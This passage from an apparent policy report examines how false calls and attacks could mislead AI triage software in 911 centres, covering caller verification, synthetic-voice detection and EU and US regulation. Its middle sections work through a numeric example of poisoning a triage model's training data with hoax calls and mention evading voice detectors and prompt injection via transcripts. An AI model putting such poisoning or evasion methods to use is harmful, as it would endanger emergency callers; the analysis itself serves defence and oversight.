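Floods are probably not the main cause of lost capacity. The 2025 report by MS-ISAC and the Alliance counts 18 attacks that disrupted dispatch software in 2024, for an average of 15 days each, and ransomware was the most common type of attack. Motorola Solutions' *Cyber Risks to 911*, which summarises a later report by the Alliance, attributes every attack on call-handling systems in 2024 and 2025 to ransomware. That seems inconsistent with the 2024 flood, unless the later count left floods out. Understaffing can have a similar effect without any attack. In Oakland, California, more than 123,000 callers in 2023, 40% of the total, waited at least 40 seconds, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026).

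The priority given to each call also matters more when a centre loses capacity. When damaged cables cut off the Oakland police department's 911 system, its call-takers moved to the county's centre and handled only top-priority calls, according to KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption*. If a centre used a triage model to apply such a rule during a flood of calls, a patient whose call the model rated too low might get no response instead of a slow one.

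### False agreement between callers

Several people reporting the same fire are more convincing than one, so software could reasonably raise an incident's priority as reports accumulate. The danger is that it treats the reports as independent when they are not. In this invented example, the odds of a real incident start at 1 to 100, and each independent report multiplies them by 20:

| Reports | Probability if the callers are independent | Probability if one source is behind them all |
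|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

Software that always used the middle column would treat an event that one person had invented as almost certain. Synthetic voices make such a hoax easier. Brandon May, a forensic psychologist, told KBIA that he could clone his own voice for less than $20 and change its pitch and pauses, so a single hoaxer could plausibly sound like several witnesses. The FBI advises being wary when only one person reports an event that many should have seen, but that advice would be less useful against such a hoaxer.

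Several callers backing up the same false story would mislead this kind of software. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that coordinated threats led to the evacuation of several university campuses in early 2026, but threatening several campuses is different from having several callers support one story.

Even honest callers may not be independent sources. If a false report of a shooting spreads on social media, dozens of worried people may call about it, all with real phone numbers and sincere voices. The software should therefore estimate how many separate observations the calls are based on. Callers at the scene who describe it from different positions provide much better evidence than callers who repeat the same sentence. But requiring a second witness would be dangerous, because someone who collapses at home may have only one person to call for them.

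### Separate emergencies filed as duplicates

Duplicate detection saves time by grouping calls made near a known incident soon after the first report. It can mistakenly include a call from someone nearby who has a different emergency.

The risk grows quickly with the size of the area. Suppose a city of 100 square kilometres produces 150 unrelated calls an hour, spread evenly. A circle with a radius of 250 metres covers about 0.2 square kilometres, so there is a 25% chance of at least one unrelated call from inside it within the hour. Doubling the radius quadruples the area and raises the chance to about 69%. Real calls cluster in busy districts, so the chance would be higher there.

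The caller's words can distinguish many of these cases, but not all. A man who says "there's been an accident" might be reporting a fall on a building site next to a car crash. If the software groups his call with the crash, it hides the fall and wrongly counts his call as further confirmation of the crash.

A false first report makes this worse. The software may attach a real call to an incident that does not exist, and when the crew finds nothing and closes the incident, the real call may be closed too. A centre could reduce this risk by having someone check every grouped call before closing the incident. Checking would take back some of the time the grouping saved, but it could wait until the rush was over.

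### False calls in the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later. If a centre or its supplier retrains the model on call records, an attacker could do this by making false calls, without access to the computers.

The additive model described earlier, which gives each phrase a weight, shows how this could work. Suppose the records contain 1,000 cardiac arrests and 151,000 other calls. Two phrases, one common and one rare, are both 30 times more frequent in the arrest calls, so they have the same weight. Then 300 hoax calls containing each phrase enter the records, labelled as non-arrests:

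| Phrase | Arrest calls containing it | Other calls containing it | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 600 | 3,020 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Rare | 30 | 151 | +3.4 | +2.3 |

The weight of the common phrase hardly changes, but the rare one loses about a third of its weight, even though 300 calls are only 0.2% of the records. In the earlier example, a call with "he collapsed" followed by a phrase with a weight of +3.4 had a 66% probability of being an arrest. With a weight of +2.3, the same call would have a probability of 40%, too low to set off an alert at a threshold of 50%. This would mainly harm people who describe an arrest in unusual words, such as speakers of a dialect.

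The labels in this example are correct, since none of the hoax calls concerned a real arrest. Checking outcomes against a national registry, as the Copenhagen researchers did, would therefore not prevent the damage. It would prevent the opposite kind of damage, which occurs when a centre records invented arrests as real ones. That kind takes far fewer false calls, because real arrests are rare. If a harmless phrase occurred in 0.1% of both arrest and other calls, 30 false calls labelled as arrests would give it a weight of +3.4. Honest callers who used the phrase would then get a higher priority than they needed.

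These numbers are invented, and the attack would be hard to carry out. The false calls would all need the same unusual wording, so a supplier should be able to spot and remove them fairly easily. The attacker would probably not know when the supplier retrained the model or whether the attack had worked. Neural networks also learn in more complicated ways than this, so their errors would be harder to predict.

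A supplier can compare the old and new models on a fixed set of calls with verified outcomes before using the new one. This would reveal a general decline, but it could miss errors on calls containing a rare phrase unless the set included enough of them. In Pandagle's interview, the answer to a question about how Intrado protects its AI against data poisoning covered security certification and secure software development. Both are useful, but neither shows whether anyone checks the training calls.

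### When call-takers stop believing the alerts

Repeated false alerts can also change how call-takers respond, even if the model stays the same. If false calls had doubled the Copenhagen model's roughly twelve daily alerts, the share that were real would have fallen from about 17% to 8%, and staff might have taken the alerts less seriously.

False alerts could reduce the number of patients a model helps without changing its sensitivity. Suppose a model correctly flags 50 cardiac arrests a year that call-takers would otherwise miss. If they act on half of these alerts, the model helps 25 patients. If a run of false alerts makes them act on only one in five, it helps ten, although it has flagged the same 50 arrests.

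Hoaxes may cause less of this fatigue than expected, because a call-taker who believes an invented story will think the alert was right. If the crew later finds nobody, the call-taker is likely to blame the caller instead of the software. Alerts that seem wrong at the time, for example because noise has corrupted the transcript, would probably undermine trust more. A manager might then raise the alert threshold to reduce false alerts, and the model would miss more real emergencies even after the false calls had stopped.

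## Telling false calls from real ones, and limiting the damage

Centres could prevent most of these harms if they could recognise a false call while the caller was still on the line. Signals such as a verified number, the phone's location and the sound of the voice can help, but none of them shows directly whether the emergency is real. Hoaxers can pass some of these checks and honest callers can fail them, so centres also have to limit the damage from false calls they miss.

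### What a verified number proves

American phone companies verify callers' numbers with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed token, which contains the caller's number, the company's name and a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature to confirm who issued the token. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes three grades:

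| Grade | What the company claims to know |
|---|---|
| A | Who its customer is, and that the customer may use this number |
| B | Who its customer is, but not whether the customer may use the number |
| C | Neither, for example because the call came from abroad |

The grade is only as reliable as the company that gives it. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that had falsified numbers and played an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that more than half of 12,900 calls that falsified the numbers of banks, shops and healthcare providers had an A or a B. Banks want stricter rules, but several phone companies also told the FCC that wrong grades are a problem.

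Many calls arrive without a token because older parts of the phone network cannot carry one. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, found that the share of US calls that arrived with a signed token fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. A missing token is therefore too common to be a useful sign of a hoax.

Even a correct A shows only that the caller is authorised to use the number. A hoaxer who calls from their own phone can get an A, and so can a school secretary who passes on a threat she believes. A low grade is equally weak evidence that the caller is lying. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for deaf people's phone calls, fears that its users' calls may get a C. *Using STIR/SHAKEN to Prevent SWATTING* (Kowdley, Straub and Fox, 2025) reports that hoaxers use such relay services too. But a centre that distrusted relay calls would mostly penalise deaf people.

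Kowdley and colleagues recommend showing the result to the call-taker as one piece of evidence among several. Newer internet-based 911 networks check the token and send the result to the centre with the call. In *Spoofing Mitigation Document Available for Public Review & Comment*, NENA asks centres to write down how call-takers should use the grade, since an unexplained letter on a screen could easily mislead them. Older equipment has less room for the grade, and NENA describes two workable ways to display it there but doubts that one design will suit everyone. Most hoaxes arrive on ten-digit lines, so a centre that displayed the grade only for 911 calls would not have it for the calls where it might help most.

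### Location, call-backs and questions

A phone's location can contradict a caller's story. If someone claims to be hiding inside a school but the phone is in another state, the call-taker has good reason to doubt the story. Some mismatches are innocent, as when a mother calls about a frightening message from her son at a distant university. A matching location shows that the phone is nearby, but the caller may still be lying.

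A falsified number can also produce a false address. *Trustworthy Location* (Tschofenig, 2014), an internet standards document, explains that centres use the calling number to look up the location of landlines and some internet phones. April Heinze's statement to KBIA that callers cannot spoof their location on 911 therefore needs qualifying, at least where centres still depend on this lookup. NENA's guidance for internet-based networks now covers falsified locations as well as falsified numbers.

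Calling the number back can expose a hoaxer who falsified it, because the real owner may answer and know nothing about the call. However, a hoaxer who controls the number can answer it themselves. The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers call-backs ineffective against internet numbers, which people can obtain and discard within seconds. An unanswered call-back is even weaker evidence, because a genuine caller may be hiding, unconscious or giving chest compressions. Kowdley and colleagues suggest that centres sign their outgoing calls, so that a verified name such as "Brazos County 911" appears on the caller's phone. This should make genuine callers more likely to answer, although Straub's employer, TransUnion, sells the service.

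Detailed questions test whether the caller knows the place and can keep the story consistent. *Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a poster from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests asking callers who use another line why they did not dial 911, and asking any caller about background sounds that do not fit the story. It also recommends repeating questions, because a caller who is inventing details may change them. APCO is preparing training in questions so specific that software could not find the answers in public records or on social media. Its head, Mel Maier, would not give KBIA examples, in case they helped hoaxers.

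This approach can misjudge both false and real calls. The Alliance reports that hoaxers research family names and building layouts before they call, so a correct answer shows only that the caller knows something about the place. Real callers may answer wrongly because they are frightened or new to the area. For example, a visitor who has just heard shots may not know the name of the street.

CISA suggests agreeing a code word in advance with likely targets of swatting and storing it in the dispatch system. A caller who claims to be that person but does not know the word is suspicious. But someone in real danger may forget the word, and a neighbour reporting a break-in at the house would not know it.

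A second witness is better evidence than any of these checks, if that person has seen the place and is not repeating the first caller's story. The Alliance recommends arranging contacts at schools and companies in advance, so that a call-taker can quickly ask someone on site. However, a contact may know only what is happening in their own part of the building, and private homes, the most frequent targets, rarely have a contact.

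### How well people recognise synthetic voices

People do only slightly better than guessing on recent voice clones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which listeners could tell whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes two earlier tests, one with 529 people and the other with more than 1,200, in which listeners were right 73% of the time. Synthetic voices have probably improved since then, but the fall from 73% to 60% does not measure that improvement because the tests also used different recordings.

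People's accuracy at detecting voice deepfakes varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports many results between 60% and 80%. University students in one study were 42% accurate, and accuracy was 16% in another that mixed real and synthetic speech within a recording. A hoaxer could also use such a mixture, so a few natural-sounding sentences should not reassure a call-taker much.

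The test closest to a hoax call used recordings of phone scams. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants classified an average of 6 out of 16 clips correctly (37.5%). The study's separate measure of how well they could tell synthetic voices from human ones was about zero, so although reversing their answers would have given a higher score, the safer conclusion is that they were guessing. They judged largely by emotion and manner of speaking, which synthetic voices increasingly imitate. Participants who had received education about phishing still misclassified an average of 9.6 clips.

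These people were listening to recordings. A call-taker can ask questions and may notice an odd delay before each answer, but also has to type, find the address and send help. It is hard to predict which of these differences matters more.

### Detectors on a phone line

Software can detect synthetic speech from traces that people do not hear, but a phone line removes or alters some of them. Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of human voices it wrongly flags equals the share of synthetic voices it misses.

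Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a detector based on 36 features of speech. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when recordings were compressed differently from its training data. At that rate, it would flag almost one human caller in four and miss almost one synthetic voice in four. The error rate of a simpler version, which used only four features related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so it was hardly more accurate on the mismatched recordings. Both were small models trained on recordings from a 2019 collection, so the results are a reason for caution about compression but don't measure the error rate of the best current products.

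Lost packets make the problem worse. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the measured features of real and fake speech overlapped heavily when severe packet loss was added to compression. The paper's detector separated the two better, especially with the Opus format, but had more trouble with EVS, a format that mobile networks use, when the audio was badly damaged. A centre would therefore need test results for the formats its callers use.

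Compression can also make a human voice look synthetic. Some speech generators contain neural codecs, so a detector that looks for a codec's traces may flag a human whose voice has passed through a similar one. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors which relied on such traces were the most fragile. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of compression on genuine and fake speech separately. At low bitrates, the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise as genuine, while a third, X-Codec, caused more trouble with fakes. Most emergency calls still use conventional formats, but the problem could grow if phone networks adopt neural ones.

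Kim and colleagues reduced the errors by retraining a codec to preserve the evidence a detector needs. This also helped detectors that were not used in the training. However, a 911 centre could not apply this remedy itself, because it does not control the codecs in callers' phones and networks.

Independent results for deepfake detectors on phone-quality sound are still scarce. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), written by a company that sells a detector, describes a promising test by Podonos. Podonos passes 4,524 clips through simulated landline, mobile and internet calls, and does not disclose which format each clip went through. But it had published no results for these phone versions, so the company's first place gives an emergency call centre no evidence of how well the detector works on phone calls.

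### New voices and deliberate evasion

A detector is trained on speech from the generators its developers had available. Newer generators may leave different traces, or fewer, so tests on familiar voices can overstate how well the detector will recognise new ones. Call-takers may not catch the fakes it misses. In a large study by Müller and colleagues (2022), summarised in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fake.

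None of these detection results come from tests of deliberate evasion. Detectors would presumably do worse against someone who could test many altered versions of a voice and keep one that passed. An outsider would find this harder against a real centre, which does not show callers their scores, but easier if the centre used a detector the attacker could also obtain. A hoaxer can also use their own voice, which even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not flag.

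The opposite error affects people who need a synthetic voice. People who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease or throat surgery may type messages for a device to speak. Some phones and watches also call the emergency services with an automated message after detecting a crash or a fall. Kowdley and colleagues list the sound of typing and a tone that does not match the emergency as possible signs of swatting, and a caller using a speech device could produce both. A centre that treated a synthetic voice as proof of a hoax would dismiss real calls from some of the people least able to explain themselves.

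Detecting a synthetic voice is most useful when it contradicts something the caller has claimed. A synthetic voice is suspicious if the caller claims to be a father shouting from his kitchen, but it may be genuine if the caller says it is speaking for a disabled person. The call-taker can ask why the voice is synthetic, but a hoaxer can give the same explanation.

### The Philippine filter

The Philippine interior department announced its filter for AI-generated and automated prank calls on 17 March 2026, after someone had reported an AI-generated call to Francis Fajardo, the head of the national 911 office. Neither the department nor Villamente's *911 now blocks AI, robo prank calls* reported how many synthetic voices the filter catches, how many genuine callers it flags, or how it was tested.

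It is also unclear what happens to a flagged call. The headline of the announcement mentions blocking, while Fajardo spoke of filtering, which could mean anything from a warning on the screen to a dropped call. The department did say that the system automatically gives lower priority to numbers with a pattern of prank reports. This is a reasonable way to deal with a teenager making prank calls, but a number's history is a poor reason to delay help for a serious report, because families share phones and someone who has made many needless calls may later have a heart attack.

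### Ten hoaxes among 500,000 calls

Suppose a centre receives 500,000 calls a year, of which ten are hoaxes. It buys a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, much better than the compressed-speech results of Sukhdeve and colleagues:

hoaxes flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

genuine calls flagged = 499,990 × 0.01 ≈ 5,000

positive predictive value = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.19%

The centre would get about 14 flags a day, and roughly one every five or six weeks would be a hoax. Even if the detector caught every hoax, the share of flags that were hoaxes would barely change, because it depends almost entirely on how many genuine calls the detector flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.998%.

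The result depends heavily on which calls the detector checks:

| Detector and calls checked | Hoaxes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, all calls | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| 23.5% error rate on both kinds of call, all calls | 7.7 | 117,500 | 0.007% |
| 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 2,000 reports of shootings, bombs or hostages | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |

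The second case uses the error rate that Sukhdeve and colleagues measured. It assumes that all ten hoaxers use synthetic voices and all genuine callers are human. If only four hoaxers used synthetic voices, even the better detector would catch only about four hoaxes, because it detects synthetic voices and does not check whether the caller's story is true.

The third case assumes that all ten hoaxes are among the 2,000 violent reports. If only those reports were checked, a flag would be more reliable, and informative enough to pass on to the police. But the 20 genuine callers wrongly flagged would be reporting real shootings, bombs and hostage-takings, so each wrong flag would be more dangerous than when more calls are checked.

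This supports the rule Maier and Heinze both described to KBIA, that a report of a life-threatening emergency always gets a response. CISA similarly tells centres to treat every call as legitimate until they can show otherwise. If only one in a hundred of the 5,000 wrongly flagged calls concerned a life in danger, a centre that refused help to flagged callers would deny help to 50 people in danger a year to stop nine or ten hoaxes.

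The rule can put people in danger, because armed responses to hoaxes have injured and killed people. When a call is doubtful, police can still go to the address but approach it differently.

### Advice or blocking

Suppliers disagree about what software should do with a suspected hoax. SecureLogix, which sells call authentication to 911 centres, describes scoring each call's risk from its number, location and route, then blocking or redirecting high-scoring calls before a call-taker hears them. This may help against a flood of identical robocalls, but the company does not say how many genuine callers it would stop. A genuine call from a busy area that arrives by an unusual route could look risky for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

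*AikiTech* describes a more cautious design. A language model reads the live transcript and the call data, then shows evidence for and against the call being a hoax. It cannot route calls or delay a response. The company has tested it on invented scenarios and public recordings of emergency calls, and offers to assess a centre's past calls, but its product description contains no accuracy figures. Because the tool works from transcripts, transcription errors could mislead it, and the model might follow a caller's words as instructions. Its advisory role limits the harm only if call-takers keep judging the call for themselves.

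### Software that may only raise a priority

One safeguard is to let a triage model raise the call-taker's priority but never lower it:

final priority = the higher of the call-taker's priority and the model's priority

If the call-taker has already chosen a high priority, no reassuring phrase, missing word or deliberate attack on the model can lower it. This protects against under-triage, the more dangerous error in a medical emergency, without a detector of false calls.

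The main objection is that false alarms add up. A centre might use separate models for cardiac arrest, stroke, violence and other emergencies, each able to raise a call's priority. The Copenhagen model wrongly flagged 2.6% of calls that didn't involve a cardiac arrest. If five models each had that false alarm rate and made independent mistakes, about 12% of calls involving none of their target emergencies would set off at least one alarm. A hoaxer would also have five chances to raise a call's priority.

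"Never lower" is also misleading when ambulances are scarce, because keeping a call's priority unchanged does not fully protect the patient. If a model wrongly moves one patient to the front of the queue, everyone behind them waits longer.

It also removes one reason that centres buy such software. Under a strict version of the rule, Seattle's software could not suggest the nurse line. A compromise is to let the software propose a lower priority only after the call-taker has finished the standard questions, and to require a second person to approve the change. That would take staff time, and the second person might accept the software's suggestion without checking it.

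For life-threatening medical calls, the case for letting a model raise a call's priority but never lower it is fairly strong, because a missed cardiac arrest does more harm than most needless ambulance trips. The case is weaker for police calls, where wrongly raising the priority could send armed officers to an innocent person's home. For those calls, a model should at most flag the call for a call-taker to recheck.

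### Handing uncertain calls to a person

A voice agent can transfer a call when it is unsure what the caller needs. In the simplest design, it handles a call alone only when its estimated probability of an emergency is very low, and transfers all other calls. This helps with muddled calls, but a model can be confident and wrong when its input is clear but false, such as when a caller lies or a transcript turns "not breathing" into "now breathing".

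Fixed rules can cover some of these cases. An agent could transfer callers to a person if they ask for one, mention a weapon or trouble breathing, or fall silent, regardless of the model's estimate. Each extra rule makes a missed emergency less likely, but also causes the agent to transfer more calls that it could have handled.

Transfers also depend on someone being free to answer. San Diego County's agent, Hyper, can answer every non-emergency call at once, according to Police1, so it could transfer more calls than the 911 operators can take at one time. A centre could show transferred calls in a separate queue, with the reason for each transfer, to help operators pick out the urgent ones, though they would still need time to read the reasons.

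### When people trust the software too much or too little

All of these designs depend on a person who can correct the software. But that person may accept the computer's output without properly weighing other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. A call-taker may follow a wrong prompt, or relax because no warning has appeared.

The Swedish ambulance trial gives the clearest evidence here of the first effect. Seeing the model's choice made dispatchers much more likely to follow it, even when the screen marked it as low-confidence. Some of this reliance was good judgement, since the model helped them choose the sickest patient more often, but they do not seem to have checked more carefully when they should have. The trial did not include deliberately misleading calls, so it does not show whether staff would follow an absurd choice as readily.

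In Copenhagen, by contrast, call-takers sometimes missed a cardiac arrest despite a correct alert. The trial could not measure whether they became less vigilant when the software gave no alert, because it included only calls the software had flagged. If they did, an attacker who suppressed an alert would benefit.

A person also adds less protection if they make the same mistakes as the model. Across all the Copenhagen calls, the model missed 15.0% of arrests and call-takers missed 22.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, only 3.4% of arrests would have been missed by both. Their mistakes seem to have overlapped much more than that. Call-takers recognised about nine in ten flagged arrests even when they could not see the alert. That would account for nearly all the arrests they recognised, so they would have recognised few of those the model missed. This inference is rough, because the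 trial excluded some flagged calls, but it is a reason not to count the call-taker and the model as two separate safeguards.

The centre can preserve call-takers' judgement by having them record their own priority before they see the model's. It could then also measure how often they changed their priority after seeing the model's, and whether the changes were improvements. But the Copenhagen alerts came only about 20 seconds before call-takers recognised a cardiac arrest, and hiding them until a person had decided would waste that lead. For a possible cardiac arrest, it is probably better to show the alert at once and require an independent judgement only before anyone lowers the priority.

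### Warning responders and checking on the way

Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, recommends sending responders to a suspicious call, telling them the call is in doubt, and alerting a supervisor. This fits the rule of always sending help. Police who know a call may be a hoax can look for signs of violence before forcing a door, which may protect the people inside.

The warning has to be informative, though. If a centre attached "possible hoax" to all 5,000 wrongly flagged calls, officers would soon learn to ignore it or, if they believed it, might approach a real shooting too slowly. Specific facts would be more useful than a score. For example, the centre could report that the call came in on a ten-digit line, that nobody else has reported shots and that the resident is not answering the phone. Officers could then weigh those facts against what they see. No one has tested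 whether such warnings reduce injuries.

Records from other agencies can make a warning more useful. In February 2026, an internet caller told a law enforcement agency that he had just shot his wife. Deputies found nothing. The address belonged to an employee of an online gaming company who had been swatted before, and a department in another state had received a similar call from the same number, according to the Alliance. It would have helped the deputies to know this before they arrived. They would still have had to go, because real violence can happen at an address that was the target of a hoax, and anyone who knew that police didn't respond to such addresses could exploit the policy.

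Independent confirmation can begin while responders are travelling. The call-taker can keep questioning the caller while a colleague rings a known contact at the school or checks a camera on site. This avoids the main objection to confirmation, that a real victim cannot wait for it. However, it needs a second member of staff, who may not be available during a flood of calls.

Confirmation should also change the response in stages. If a teacher says her classroom is quiet, officers might reasonably slow their approach, but they still need to check the rest of the building. The teacher may not have heard the shots, or may be speaking under threat. A centre should require much better evidence to cancel a response than to make it more cautious, because officers need to be at the scene to see whether anything is wrong.

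## What laws and standards require

From December 2027, European law will require suppliers to protect triage software against deliberate attacks and to test it before sale. In the United States, federal agencies and professional associations offer advice, but no federal law appears to require adversarial tests of triage software in general. Software that counts as a medical device must meet further rules in both places. None of these rules specifies how many attacks a triage model must withstand.

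### Emergency calls in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 5(d) covers software intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set the priority of a dispatch, or to triage emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association explains in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act does not ban these systems, but that call centres will have to review some of their practices.

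A cardiac arrest model like Copenhagen's clearly falls under point 5(d). A voice agent on a non-emergency line probably does too, because it decides which callers have an emergency. So, probably, does a hoax detector, since labelling a call a likely hoax is one way of classifying it. Point 5(d) has no exemption for software that detects false calls, although point 5(b), on credit scoring, exempts software that detects financial fraud. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a security tool is exempt.

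Article 6 exempts some software that performs a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A program that only transcribes calls for the archive might qualify, but the case for exemption is much weaker if a triage model uses the transcript. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on point 5(d). Such guidelines show how the Commission reads the law but do not bind the courts.

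### Testing, oversight and attacks

Three of the Act's articles matter most here:

| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for a triage model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide beforehand how many missed emergencies are too many, and include hoax calls in the test |
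| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Let call-takers reject a suggested priority easily |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate | Attack the speech recognition and the triage model, and check the calls used for retraining |

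Article 15 of the EU AI Act is unusually specific for a law, because it names both altered inputs and corrupted training data. But the words "where appropriate" let a supplier argue that a particular attack is too unlikely to matter. The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which covers a disturbance that changes the transcript. This description fits a caller who invents a shooting in plain words less well, because the model classifies the story correctly. Article 9 is a better basis for testing those calls, because hoaxes are common enough for a supplier to foresee them.

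Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults that arise when people use the system. Suppliers should therefore be concerned if the system transcribes words during a silence, even if nobody caused the error on purpose.

Article 14 may be easier to satisfy in documentation than in a working control room. Displaying the model's confidence would help a supplier argue that staff can understand its limits, but in the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed low-confidence choices almost as often as high-confidence ones. Measuring how often staff override wrong suggestions would give the supplier stronger evidence.

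For uses under point 5, the Act lets suppliers assess their own compliance, and no outside body examines the product before sale. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines. A public call centre has its own duties, including assessing the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment could reveal a problem with dialects, but the Act does not require the centre to repeat the supplier's attack tests.

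### A later date and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

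The Act includes a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. The original text exempted these systems until their design changed significantly, but those intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On those terms, a public centre that bought a triage model in mid-2027 could use it for about three years before the duties applied. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems qualify.

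*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not apply to the transparency duty for systems that talk directly to people. A voice agent must therefore make clear to European callers that it is software, but meeting this duty does not show whether a caller can mislead it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements that testers can follow. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, suppliers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards, and the Commission cited this as a main reason for proposing the delay. Without a listed standard, suppliers have to choose their own test attacks and pass mark, and justify those choices if an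 authority asks.

Even when the standards are finished, they may not specify how much testing is enough for emergency call systems. Because they must cover every kind of high-risk system, including software for recruitment and exam marking, they will probably describe how to plan and document a test without setting a limit on how many cardiac arrests a model may miss under attack.

### American advice

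The nearest American equivalent is an information sheet for emergency call centres that CISA published in March 2025. It warns that attackers may exploit weaknesses in the design of AI systems. It advises centres to write an AI implementation plan, consider a full risk assessment, find out how they use data across their systems, restrict access to that data, and include deepfakes and spoofing in their plans for cyber incidents. The advice is sensible but not binding, and it deals mainly with protecting data and systems. A centre could follow all of it without testing its triage model on false calls.

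CISA refers emergency call centres to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Measuring includes evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is more useful for planning a test. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Besides data poisoning and prompt injection, it covers evasion attacks, which alter a deployed model's input, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. A tester can use these categories to find attacks missing from a test plan, such as an instruction hidden in a note about an address, but they are less helpful for testing how a system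 handles a believable lie.

NENA and APCO, two associations of 911 professionals, write standards that centres often adopt voluntarily. NENA's security standard for internet-based 911 networks is mostly about protecting networks, equipment and access. Under a joint standard on quality assurance, centres should review samples of their calls. This helps them find common mistakes but would rarely uncover an attack. If ten of a centre's 500,000 yearly calls were hoaxes and it reviewed a random 2%, it would review one hoax every five years on average.

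In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Christopher Ramos recommends introducing the software in phases and keeping human judgement at the centre of critical decisions. The panels of police and residents he consulted in May 2025 worried about misread information and cyberattacks. His article is advice and imposes no test or legal duty.

State law has not filled the gap. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI addressed discrimination, not attacks, and legislators postponed it. Los Angeles police are considering wide use of software that monitors 911 calls and helps the most serious ones get prompt attention. The department says people will still answer the calls. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that city councilmember Monica Rodriguez said the lack of meaningful federal and state regulation made her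 uncomfortable, during a debate on a $235 million police technology contract.

A centre can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. It could require the supplier to test against each relevant category in NIST's taxonomy, share the results and repeat the tests after every update. For most American centres, this is probably the quickest way to get this testing done, but it works only if the centre asks for these terms before it signs. Lawsuits also put some pressure on suppliers and cities, but only after someone has been harmed, and a settlement sets no legal precedent.

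### When triage software is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A program that detects cardiac arrest or stroke in a caller's words has a medical purpose, but one that takes noise complaints or ranks burglaries does not.

American law excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions from its definition of a medical device, but only if the professionals can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The Copenhagen model would have trouble meeting this condition because it gave call-takers no reason for its alerts. The exclusion is also harder to claim because many American call-takers are not health professionals.

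If a triage model counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and some security duties become binding. A company that seeks the FDA's permission to sell an internet-connected device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, along with a list of the software's components. The FDA also recommends security testing, including attempts to break in. These measures would help protect a triage model and its updates from tampering, but they would do little to stop a caller from misleading it with invented symptoms.

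The EU's medical device rules usually require an independent body to approve software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act alone does not require this outside check for triage software. Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance services, notes that emergency call triage is high-risk under the Act even when it is not a medical device, so a supplier cannot avoid the Act by giving its product a non-medical purpose.

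The Omnibus set a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Relying on that date would be risky for a supplier of medical triage software, because point 5(d) applies separately to emergency triage from December 2027.

### Seattle's unreviewed prompts

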